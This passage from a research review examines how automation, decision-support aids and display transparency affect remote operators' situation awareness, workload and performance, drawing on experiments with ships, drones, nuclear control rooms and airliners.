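| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

There is good evidence that automation improves routine performance, but weaker evidence that it lowers awareness. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two. The average effect only just reached significance on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction; a two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

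The team also combined direct measures such as SAGAT with errors that might indicate poor awareness, such as following bad advice. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism that the field reasons in circles could apply here, because someone can read a gauge correctly and still trust the aid over it.

The clearest case was Li, Wickens and colleagues' simulated robotic-arm task, which was also one of the closest of the 18 experiments to remote work. Each increase in automation went with better routine performance, lower workload and worse situation awareness.

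### Where the damage might begin

Six of the 18 experiments compared aids that only gather or analyse information with aids that also help to choose an action. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team proposed that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine does some or all of the choosing for them. They linked this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves.

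Decision support falls on both sides of this boundary. Software that calculates how close the ferry and the tanker will pass is on the safer side, while software that recommends turning ten degrees to starboard is on the other, even though the operator still decides.

The evidence for the boundary is thin, however. Only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's own research group, have a score for performance after a breakdown (−0.82 and −1). Other experiments found that performance worsened at a different step. Endsley and Kaber found worse recovery when people no longer carried out the chosen action themselves. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flying task in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when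 the computer did everything. Both results concern authority over the action rather than the step from analysis to recommendation.

It is probably safer to conclude that people benefit from keeping some active part in the decision than to say at what level of automation the harm starts. But more automation also tends to bring larger gains in routine performance, so keeping people involved means giving up some of those gains.

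### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. This is a fair criticism, but two of the three were drone experiments with tiny samples, one with six participants and the other with three in each condition. Experiments that small can detect only very large effects.

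Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also reported an experiment of their own, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which used a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. Eight licensed crews of three followed procedures using a computerised procedure system, under four conditions that ranged from manual work to a high degree of automation. The data were from 2002, and the aid worked through written procedures and did not learn. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure-relief system failed to close.

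*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) on their simulator studies, reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation (F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05), the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The effect size was 0.30, which is large by the usual conventions. Neither workload nor handling of the stuck valve changed reliably, but the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and worse cooperation with the system as automation increased.

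The slides describe three more studies from the same research programme:

- In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched for out-of-the-loop episodes using awareness scores, task performance, video and interviews. They picked out 17 probable cases, against 127 observations in which operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.
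- In another experiment from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Most of the participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.
- For a 1998 experiment, the researchers later tried to calculate how automated each of six scenarios was by counting and timing the activity of the plant's automatic devices. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.

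The 1998 result led Jamieson and Skraaning to a more basic objection, that the degree of automation in a real plant may not be a single quantity, because controllers, safety interlocks and programmed sequences all operate at once. They cite a similar experience at several airlines, which wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that can't be ranked from less to more automated. The same problem arises on a remotely supervised ferry, where the autopilot may steer without the operator's approval while the collision software only gives warnings and the engine software enforces a limit that the operator cannot override.

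### What the nuclear experiment can settle

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid, but in this experiment the valve failed while the aid kept working. The questionnaire did not measure awareness of the plant's current state. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown the predicted trade-off. They also argued that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own reports, which did fit the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their original conclusion.

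The criticism of the awareness measure is convincing. After each scenario, operators judged which plant parameters had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters and still be wrong about whether it is open. A crew that was confused at the start of a scenario may also have worked out what had happened by the end. The reported statistics also seem to treat the 24 operators as independent, although the three members of each crew went through the same events.

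The operators' reports can't establish that the crews had lost situation awareness, because self-ratings often match objective awareness poorly. But licensed operators are well placed to notice when a procedure system is hard to work with, so their reports are worth taking seriously even though the performance scores showed no effect.

Remote operators face both kinds of failure, so the dispute about the valve matters less for remote work than it might seem. A cooling pump can break while the software works correctly, and the software can give bad advice about a healthy pump. An aid may help in the first case and do harm in the second. The nuclear experiment tested only the first case and found no reliable harm from more automation, but with eight crews it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

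Research on rail signalling gives some support to Jamieson and Skraaning. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of automation in a signalling simulation. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. These results are encouraging about workload under pressure, but low workload and consistent performance do not show that signallers know where every train is.

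So the nuclear studies do not refute the lumberjack effect, but they show that designers cannot assume the averages from student experiments apply in a control room. There is too little direct evidence from professionals to replace those averages.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking a machine too rarely to catch its errors, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight in a decision. Researchers can measure these behaviours by planting errors in a decision aid, leaving the correct information available elsewhere, and counting how many errors people catch.

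In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simple simulated flight. Participants tracked a target and watched gauges, which were always correct. Half also had a scripted, usually correct aid that announced events and told them what to do.

When the aid failed to announce an event, participants using it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time. The 59% and 65% figures are not directly comparable because only the first has a control group. Participants without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

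The errors also need different countermeasures. If collision-avoidance software overlooks a fishing boat, the operator will find it only by looking at the radar or cameras unprompted, so a rule about checking recommendations would not help. If the software detects the boat but recommends a turn towards it, the operator needs enough time and enough doubt to check the recommendation before accepting it.

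In slides for NASA, Wickens describes the failure to notice that something is wrong as one part of people's poor response to failing automation. This description fits errors made when the aid stayed silent well, but it fits errors made after a wrong instruction less well, because those participants knew that something was happening and acted on it. People can make the second kind of error through misplaced trust even when they have seen the right information, so better displays may not prevent it.

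### Experiments with learned models

These results come from aids far simpler than the AI systems of 2026. No meta-analysis or replication seems to have tested the link between degree of automation and operators' situation awareness when the aid is a learned model, and the closest recent research mostly measures other things.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, built an AI aid for a simulated formaldehyde plant. It combined a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely different causes are given the evidence, with reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions work. They divided 92 volunteers into four groups, which differed in whether they had paper procedures, on-screen procedures or the AI aid, and in whether alarms were ranked by priority. Each group dealt with three safety-related events.

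The volunteers with paper procedures and ranked alarms rated their procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, which is a reason not to assume that people will prefer the most advanced aid. However, these ratings do not measure awareness. Amazu and colleagues also collected SART ratings, SPAM answers and eye-tracking data, but left the effects on awareness and performance for later analysis.

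Two other studies address related questions. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examined workload and trust in simulated nuclear operations. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of drivers' workload, where they look and how much they engage in other activities. It describes mixed findings, with some studies reporting many more glances away from the road under automation. Where drivers look is only indirect evidence of awareness, because a driver watching the road may still misunderstand what is happening.

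The older results may not apply unchanged to language models. A language model can generate a plausible reason for a bad recommendation, which scripted aids usually could not. This might make errors harder to catch, although the model's answers to sceptical questions might make them easier to catch. Repeating the experiment by Skitka and colleagues with a language model would be inexpensive and would help settle which effect is larger.

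### From a student's afternoon to a remote operator's shift

Students are convenient because experimenters can recruit enough of them to detect moderate effects. They are reasonable stand-ins for operators in studies of whether people attend to a display that rarely requires action, but less suitable when the result depends on knowledge of the plant. An experienced engineer may be able to reconstruct the state of the cooling system from two readings, while a student lacks the knowledge to do so.

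The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested how much this matters in a series of experiments in which novices did simplified control-room tasks. It then checked the findings in a study of formerly licensed operators using a full-scale simulator. Research on remote operation needs both large experiments with students, to find effects, and smaller ones with professionals, to check whether those effects hold.

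The frequency of staged failures is a bigger problem. An experimenter might stage four failures in two hours, while a remote operator whose aid fails once every 500 hours would see three or four in a working year. People often miss an aid's first failure and do better on later ones because they have learned to expect them. An average over four staged failures therefore probably understates how often a working operator would miss a rare one. The nuclear experiment had this weakness too, because after the first stuck valve a crew had good reason to suspect another.

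Staged failures are also often random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. In real operations an aid may fail mainly in fog, near a particular quay or after a software update, and operators can learn the pattern. Experiments with random failures would therefore exaggerate the danger for an experienced crew. The two biases run in opposite directions, and no simple correction converts a laboratory miss rate into one for a ferry centre.

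Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable. If people who receive recommendations understand less than people who receive only analysis, and everything else is the same, the recommendation is a likely cause. That result gives a designer reason to test both versions with working operators, but it doesn't estimate how many collisions either would cause.

Short sessions also leave out the slow loss of manual skill that worried Bainbridge. Students have not yet built up that skill through years of practice, and professionals will not lose much of it in an afternoon. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same operators repeatedly over months of working with the aid.

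## Simulator experiments with remote operators of ships, aircraft and vehicles

Researchers can get closer to real working conditions by building a simulated control centre and recruiting people who know the machines. Participants see the ship, drone or aircraft mainly through screens, as they would at work, and often have to attend to several things at once. Simulators and professionals are expensive, so the samples are small. Most of these studies measure how people act or how they feel about the work, and fewer test what they know about the situation.

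### Taking control of a ship from shore

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated autonomous ships. Each person had to intervene twice. The first intervention was a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and gave the operator control. The second was a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the event and decide to step in. Five conditions varied:

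- The participants were gamers or navigators.
- They monitored passively for 5 minutes or for 30.
- They supervised one vessel or three.
- They had 20 seconds to act or 60.
- A decision support system was available or it was not.

People performed worse with three vessels, with little time and without the decision support. Monitoring time affected their boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Both gamers and navigators had skills that carried over to the task, and neither group performed better.

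This is fairly direct evidence that decision support can help a remote operator act in time. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. It reports performance rather than awareness, so operators may simply have followed the support's answer. That could well be the better strategy when they have only 20 seconds to act, in which time a ship at 12 knots covers about 120 metres.

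Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If half of the participants had each setting, every comparison was between two groups of 16, which is enough to detect only large differences. So the lack of a difference between gamers and navigators is weak evidence that a shipping company could hire gamers. The minor effect of monitoring time is also hard to extend to a night shift, because 30 minutes is only about when people began to fail in the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. Everyone also did the takeover second, after seeing things go wrong in the handover, so they were probably more alert for problems than a working operator would be.

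If aids help mainly by relieving overloaded operators, the support should have helped more with three vessels than with one. The experiment had only about eight people for each combination of support and fleet size, so it could detect such a difference only if it were very large.

Operators with similar average performance can also have different habits. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and getting stuck. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. More experienced people knew how the robot behaved and gave it time to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, but the pattern is plausible. It complicates the design of alerts, because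 an alert that comes at the right time for a novice may interrupt an expert who has already seen the problem and decided to wait.

### How many machines one person can run

Three vessels were harder to supervise than one, but companies need to know how many one operator can handle. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, suggested six. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) notes that the project's report did not explain how the project chose or tested this number.

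Arholm ran a test at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with navigation experience monitored one, three or six simulated ships for four half-hour sessions. In three of the sessions something went wrong: another vessel broke the collision rules, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failed. The control centre offered no decision support, and Arholm left out audible alarms so that people would not rely on them.

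| Ships per operator | People | Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | Self-rated workload | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 s |
| 3 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 s |
| 6 | 5 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 s |

Participants with more ships felt less aware and busier, with most of the change between one ship and three. Reaction times and the distance at which ships passed each other did not differ reliably, but groups of four or five people were unlikely to show a reliable difference. The self-ratings also need caution because awareness and workload correlated at 0.94, so the two questionnaires may have measured much the same feeling. People who felt more aware also believed they had performed better, but they did not keep a significantly greater distance from other ships.

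Engineers estimate the same limit with a formula. Fan-out is the number of similar machines that one person can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* credits the basic version to Olsen and Goodrich, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines it with two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. An extended version adds waiting time (WT):

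N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Suppose a delivery drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to four others, so the number of drones one operator can handle, N, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If the operator also loses 15 seconds each time waiting for the video to load, each drone takes 30 seconds. The operator can then attend to only two others, and N falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

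This assumes that no two drones need help at once, but in practice they may. If the times are exponentially distributed with means of 60 and 15 seconds, as in a standard queueing model, each drone would wait on average about 19 seconds for the operator when there are five drones and about 7 seconds when there are three. In the harder of Veitch's conditions, the operator had only 20 seconds to act. A fan-out of five is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a safe staffing level.

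Experimental estimates of fan-out also vary widely. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 for people working with a remote search-and-rescue robot that could not plan, and 2.30 when the robot could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots. Fan-out depends heavily on the task, so a figure from search robots is a poor guide to ferries.

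Decision support can change all three terms:

- Neglect time rises if the software predicts trouble early, because the operator can then safely leave a machine alone for longer. Better planning by the machine itself has the same effect.
- Interaction time falls if the software gathers the relevant facts and prepares a response. It rises if the operator has to check the software's work as well as the machine's.
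- Waiting time falls if the software notices trouble and puts the most urgent case first. False alarms raise it, because real problems then queue behind imaginary ones.

The formula has no term for situation awareness. It counts a machine as served once the operator has dealt with it, however little the operator understood. If an aid recommends a response and the operator accepts it in three seconds without looking, N becomes 60/3 + 1 = 21. By this measure, the operator is about four times as productive as one who takes 15 seconds to think. The disadvantage of accepting without looking appears only when a recommendation is wrong.

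Poor awareness can still enter the formula indirectly, because an operator who has lost track of a drone needs longer to deal with it, and a drone with an unnoticed fault is waiting even though it has sent no request. Fan-out calculated from logs of requests and responses will leave out this waiting time, since a takeover begins with no request.

Fan-out is also an average, and a single emergency can take up all of an operator's attention. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to control automated vehicles remotely at road works, takes up a question from earlier research about how many extra operators are needed when one vehicle requires a person full-time. If that person was supervising N vehicles, the others could need as many as N − 1 extra operators, which matters for staffing robotaxi fleets.

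### Noticing a problem and feeling informed

An assistant developed at NASA seems to have helped most with waiting time. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In every 15-minute trial, either one drone's battery drained unusually fast or a weather inversion spread over the area and affected all four drones.

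In half the trials, the pilots had the assistant, which followed a script. It displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the score changed. When the score reached 50, it recommended an action, such as returning to base, with the right drones already selected. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
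| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART, maximum 46) | 27.40 | 27.25 |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in objective performance, but the counts for the battery fault suggest that the assistant helped. Eight pilots acted on the fault only with the assistant, and none did so only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 128 experiments.

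Response times suggest that the gain came mostly from pilots starting to respond sooner. With the battery fault, pilots took an average of 25 seconds to open a possible response with the assistant and 74 seconds without it. They then took another 7 seconds to carry it out with the assistant and 10 seconds without it. These averages come from two to four people each and exclude pilots who never responded.

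The assistant hardly changed the pilots' ratings of their own awareness. Most of the pilots without it did not know that a battery was failing, so they had no reason to rate themselves lower. Freezing the simulation for SAGAT questions shortly after the fault began would probably have shown a difference between the two conditions. Dulchinos and colleagues also suggest that two effects may have cancelled out, because pilots with an assistant may watch the batteries less but learn about the risks it reports. SAGAT questions about the batteries of the three healthy drones could also test this.

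The assistant's advice was always suitable. Nine of the ten pilots followed it in both of their assisted trials, and the tenth acted before it arrived. In each kind of trial, half of the pilots carried out their first action without previewing it. That did no harm here, but the same behaviour would let a pilot carry out a wrong recommendation unchecked. The experiment therefore shows a benefit when the aid works but did not measure the harm when it fails.

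Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested an aid that summarised a robot's surroundings without recommending a response. University staff and students supervised a real robot as it searched a mock disaster site for victims, while also solving puzzles about rotated shapes. The robot followed a set route by itself, but they could switch to driving it by hand. In one of two five-minute runs, the screen displayed scores between 0 and 1 for signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and noise in the laser sensor that the robot used to navigate. A warning sounded when a score rose.

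With the scores, the 14 people in the analysis switched control mode sooner after a change, reported less workload and had more trust in their own awareness. They did not find significantly more victims or do better on the puzzles. Ruan and colleagues tested 12 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and the lowest, for workload, was 0.007. Ruan and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, which seems right. The warning sound may also have contributed more than the scores to the faster switching, especially since the training had recommended switching to manual control when something changed.

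Ruan and colleagues did not test whether the participants' awareness had improved along with their trust in it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives designers another reason to be wary of self-ratings. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone as up to three others closed in on it from 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Adding a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger raised their SART scores compared with screens alone, without adding to their workload. They also rated their awareness higher with the vest and no view of the scene than with four camera feeds and no vest. The vest may have been enough for this task, which consisted of noticing where hazards came from. An operator who had to decide what to do next would also need to know what was coming and where there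 was room to go.

### Deciding what to leave off the screen

An aid can also help by showing operators less information. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing maritime technology*, studied engineers monitoring a ship's engine room from shore, which is difficult because there are so many readings. They built two displays that grouped readings by the question they help to answer, such as whether the cylinders are cooling properly. One display showed every reading, while the other showed only those that earlier research had rated important and let engineers click to open the rest. Neither display adapted to what was happening in the engine room.

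Sixteen marine engineers used both displays in four simulated scenarios of nine and a half minutes, each with two faults. They called out any abnormal readings, and the simulation froze three times per scenario for SAGAT questions. These covered perception and comprehension but not projection, so the experiment did not test whether either display helped engineers anticipate trouble.

In the two easier scenarios, awareness scores and fault detection were similar across the displays. In the two harder ones, engineers with the shorter display answered fewer comprehension questions correctly and found the work more demanding. They were also slower and less likely to detect the faults, which were a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter.

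Each of these faults changed at least one reading that both displays showed all the time, so the shorter display did not hide them. Han and colleagues blame the clicking. They had expected engineers to open the extra readings occasionally, when the main ones were unclear, but most opened them continually and kept their attention around the mouse pointer. All the engineers attended to the relevant readings at least once while a fault was developing, but some still did not realise anything had changed. In the harder scenarios, some reported the new value correctly without recognising it as new.

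So an engineer could perceive a reading but miss its meaning, as the students did in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment. Marking the reading as recently changed might have helped.

Another possible explanation is that the full display gave engineers more signs of the same fault, and so more chances to notice it. The clicking and the smaller number of signs may both have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also did not include an ordinary, ungrouped display, so it cannot show whether either design improves on current practice.

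How much an AI filter hinders operators by removing information depends on how they get it back. Nine of the engineers said the amount of information was about right and only one complained of overload, so there may have been little clutter to remove. Han and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of help to the operator's awareness, workload and stress. That could be useful, but an operator who relies on readings being in a familiar place may then have to search for them when workload or stress is high.

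### Arriving without the picture

Some remote operators join only when somebody needs them, so they start without situation awareness. In theory this should be a serious handicap. NASA tested this for ground operators who would support airliners flown by a single pilot. In *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2015) had 35 commercial pilots take the ground role in six scenarios of 15 to 30 minutes. Each scenario involved a problem in flight, such as a critically ill passenger or the loss of a hydraulic pump, and ended with a diversion to another airport.

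In a third of the scenarios, the ground operator was a specialist who had never seen the aircraft before the call for help. In another third, the operator had been watching ten aircraft, including the one that would need help. In the remaining third, the operator had also been watching ten aircraft, and the crew of the one that would need help had already contacted the operator about something minor. When the serious call came, the operator's other aircraft automatically went to other dispatchers, so the operator could act as the captain's first officer.

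Operators answered a question about their awareness or workload every two to four minutes. Operators who had watched the aircraft beforehand did not answer more of the awareness questions correctly. The only reliable difference in awareness favored the specialists, who took 5.0 seconds to answer, compared with 6.7 seconds for operators who had watched the aircraft without any earlier contact. Some pilots said they had trouble putting their previous aircraft out of mind and mixed up which aircraft had which problem. After the simulation, pilots rated the specialist arrangement as slightly safer.

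The scenarios should have favoured the operators who had been watching. All the flights were in the same part of the Rocky Mountains, so those operators had already seen the weather and knew which airports were open. In a real centre, the aircraft might be spread across the country. It is therefore surprising that advance knowledge did not help, although the study could have missed a small benefit.

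Brandt and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that much of what an operator knew before an emergency is no longer relevant afterward. The time to the original destination matters less than the location of the right checklist and the weather at the nearest airports. The ground station displayed such information and included a tool that listed the best runways for an emergency landing and suggested routes to them. But every operator had these displays, so the experiment cannot show that they made catching up so easy.

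The aircraft also still had a captain, who could explain what had happened. A shore operator taking over an uncrewed ship has no such help, and neither does an assistant called to an empty robotaxi. All the emergencies also happened en route, when there was more time to respond. Brandt and colleagues accept that even a short delay could be too long during an aborted landing. They suggest scheduling ground support for take-offs and landings, since their timing is known in advance.

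The station also had tools to replace what two pilots normally get from sitting side by side. One panel displayed who was flying, who was talking to air traffic control and who was entering changes into the flight computer. Both pilots could open the same chart or checklist and see each other's marks on it. Participants rated these tools as useful, and a live video of the captain as less useful. That fits the idea of common ground, because a tick on a shared checklist establishes that the other pilot has completed a step, which seeing their face on a screen usually does not.

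### Language models at the console

The aids in these experiments were scripts, scores, alerts and display layouts. Researchers have begun to test language models at operator consoles, but the early experiments provide little evidence about situation awareness.

Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, built an assistant around a vision-language model, which processes images and text. It is designed to interpret information from a drone searching for casualties, summarise the state of the mission and suggest tasks. Seven people monitored a simulated mission with the standard displays and with the assistant. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the assistant, and rated it highly for trust and clarity.

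The task lasted about five minutes, and the questionnaire covered workload, trust and communication but not awareness. People also tend to rate a new assistant favourably when they have just used it in a laboratory. These ratings are a reason to run a larger experiment, but they cannot show whether the participants knew more about the casualties or had stopped looking for themselves.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) further reduces the operator's work. One language-model agent turns a spoken or written instruction into a plan for up to five drones by writing code, and each drone has another agent that checks possible incidents. In terms of fan-out, the planning agent reduces interaction time and the checking agents reduce how often the operator has to step in. The work involved no human participants and presents its implications for operators as hypotheses.

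If a checking agent classifies a column of smoke as harmless, the operator may never hear about it. The operator feels less busy and the fan-out goes up whether or not the agent was right, so workload ratings would not reveal an error. To find out how much awareness the operator has lost, a researcher would have to freeze the mission after such a decision and ask the operator what each drone has detected.

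Measuring situation awareness is practical in drone control. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality display for supervising a drone fleet. It measured six expert pilots' situation awareness with self-ratings and with questions asked while the task was paused. One question was why the automation had stopped for particular drones. An operator who has only been accepting a language model's suggestions might find that hard to answer, even if every suggestion was good.

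## Experiments on showing operators the machine's reasoning

An operator may not know why a drone has stopped simply because the screen doesn't give the reason. Transparency means displaying what a machine is doing and why, what it predicts will happen, and its level of uncertainty. If transparency keeps operators aware of the situation, designers can add automation without reducing that awareness. In their review of the evidence, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call such a result a "free lunch".

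Engineers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a remote-control system so smooth that the operator forgets it is there. The experiments below tried to make the machine more noticeable.

### Three levels of transparency

Eight of the 17 experiments in the review based their displays on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent here is a robot or software that pursues goals with some independence. The model has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes what the agent should convey at each level.

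Suppose a drone is carrying blood samples to a hospital on the far side of a bay. It can fly 6 kilometres straight across the water or 8 kilometres around the shore, and the software recommends the shore. The display could include:

- **Level 1, the agent's current state, goals and plans.** "Take the shore route to the hospital. Battery at 70%."
- **Level 2, its reasoning and the constraints it considered.** "Headwind of 7 metres per second over the bay, 2 along the shore."
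- **Level 3, its predictions and how uncertain they are.** "Shore route: arrive with 29% battery. Bay route: arrive with 20%. The wind reading for the bay is an hour old."

The drone flies at 15 metres per second in still air and uses 4% of its battery per minute. The headwind slows it to 8 metres per second over the bay, so the crossing takes 12.5 minutes, while the longer shore route takes just over 10. But if the wind over the bay has since dropped to 2 metres per second, the crossing would take less than 8 minutes and leave 39% of the battery, so the recommendation would be wrong. An operator who sees only Level 1 has no particular reason to suspect this, whereas one who sees all three levels knows to ask for a new wind reading.

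None of these messages would warn the operator of a helicopter approaching along the shore if the software had not detected it. The operator could answer every question about the software's plan, reasons and predictions and still not know the helicopter was there. Experiments on transparency have often measured only operators' awareness of the machine, which is different from awareness of the world it operates in.

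Designers don't always have to display all three levels. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) notes that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

### Which operators became more aware

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. The results depended partly on the operators' tasks.

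| Operator's task | Papers | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one: better on SAGAT, unchanged on SART | Unchanged | Mostly more accurate; response times mixed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Better with drones and in one nuclear experiment; unchanged in two other nuclear experiments and with a simple robot | Mostly unchanged or lower | Mostly better |
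| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Better in one experiment with a robot squad member; otherwise mostly unchanged | Mixed | Rarely measured |

Evidence on awareness is most limited for software that only makes proposals, with just one experiment measuring it. In that experiment, people planned missions for a crewed helicopter working with drones. They answered more questions correctly when the simulation stopped but did not rate their own awareness higher, another mismatch between objective scores and self-ratings.

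There is better evidence that reasons help people judge proposals. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), students used a simulated planning agent to choose between two plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. Bhaskara reports that adding the agent's reasons increased how often they correctly accepted its advice by 11%, to 87%. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rate only to 89%. Neither addition slowed responses. In a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, people did best with the most information but took longer to respond.

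Van de Merwe and colleagues could not average the sizes of these effects because some papers reported few statistics. They also warn that samples ranged from 10 to 176 people and that 12 of the 17 papers used participants without expertise in the task.

### Awareness of the machine and awareness of the world

The clearest case of improved awareness comes from an experiment with a simulated robot squad member, which carries supplies for infantry and decides for itself when to move, reroute or take cover. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while following the robot's status on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display. The simplest included the robot's plans, and the others added, in turn, its main reason, its predictions and its uncertainty.

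People understood the robot's actions better, and were better at predicting them, when they saw its plans, reasons and predictions than when they saw only its plans and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further, and workload did not change. The SAT model links reasons to comprehension, so it is slightly surprising that adding predictions improved comprehension. Perhaps predictions make the reasons easier to understand. For example, a detour to save power makes more sense if the display also shows that the robot would otherwise run out.

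All of these questions were about the robot. A separate experiment in the review found little evidence that transparency helped people detect targets around the robot. So a display can improve a soldier's understanding of the robot without improving their ability to spot threats nearby.

Skraaning and Jamieson ran three control-room experiments on transparency with licensed nuclear operators. Operators rated their awareness higher when they received messages about which equipment had failed and why. Messages listing only the failed equipment made no difference. In another experiment, a program started up the whole plant by itself while two additional displays showed its past and current activities. The displays did not improve operators' awareness of the process, and operators detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less often.

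Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the program at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, transparency can make operators less aware of the plant by making them more aware of the program. It would probably be safer to put the program's activity on the screens that operators already watch, for instance by marking a valve as "closing, to reduce pressure" on the plant diagram.

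Van de Merwe later tested transparency in a task much closer to the remote ferry. In the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, observations and interviews with 11 navigators established what information people need to supervise a collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe then developed display concepts in workshops with five navigators. The earlier review had suggested that such a display might show boxes around detected objects, labels for their type and collision risk, and possible manoeuvres compared by fuel, time and safety.

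In a controlled experiment, 34 navigators supervised collision avoidance with these concepts. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, and the thesis concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. This is stronger evidence for shipping than another student experiment would provide. A collision display also has an advantage over the extra screens in the nuclear experiment, because much of what it shows about the system also describes the ship's surroundings. A box around a tanker shows where the tanker is and that the software has detected it. But the box could also draw attention away from a fishing boat that the software has missed, so any test should include undetected vessels. An independent replication would also help, since the same group reviewed the field, designed the display and tested it.

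### A detail that seemed to discourage checking

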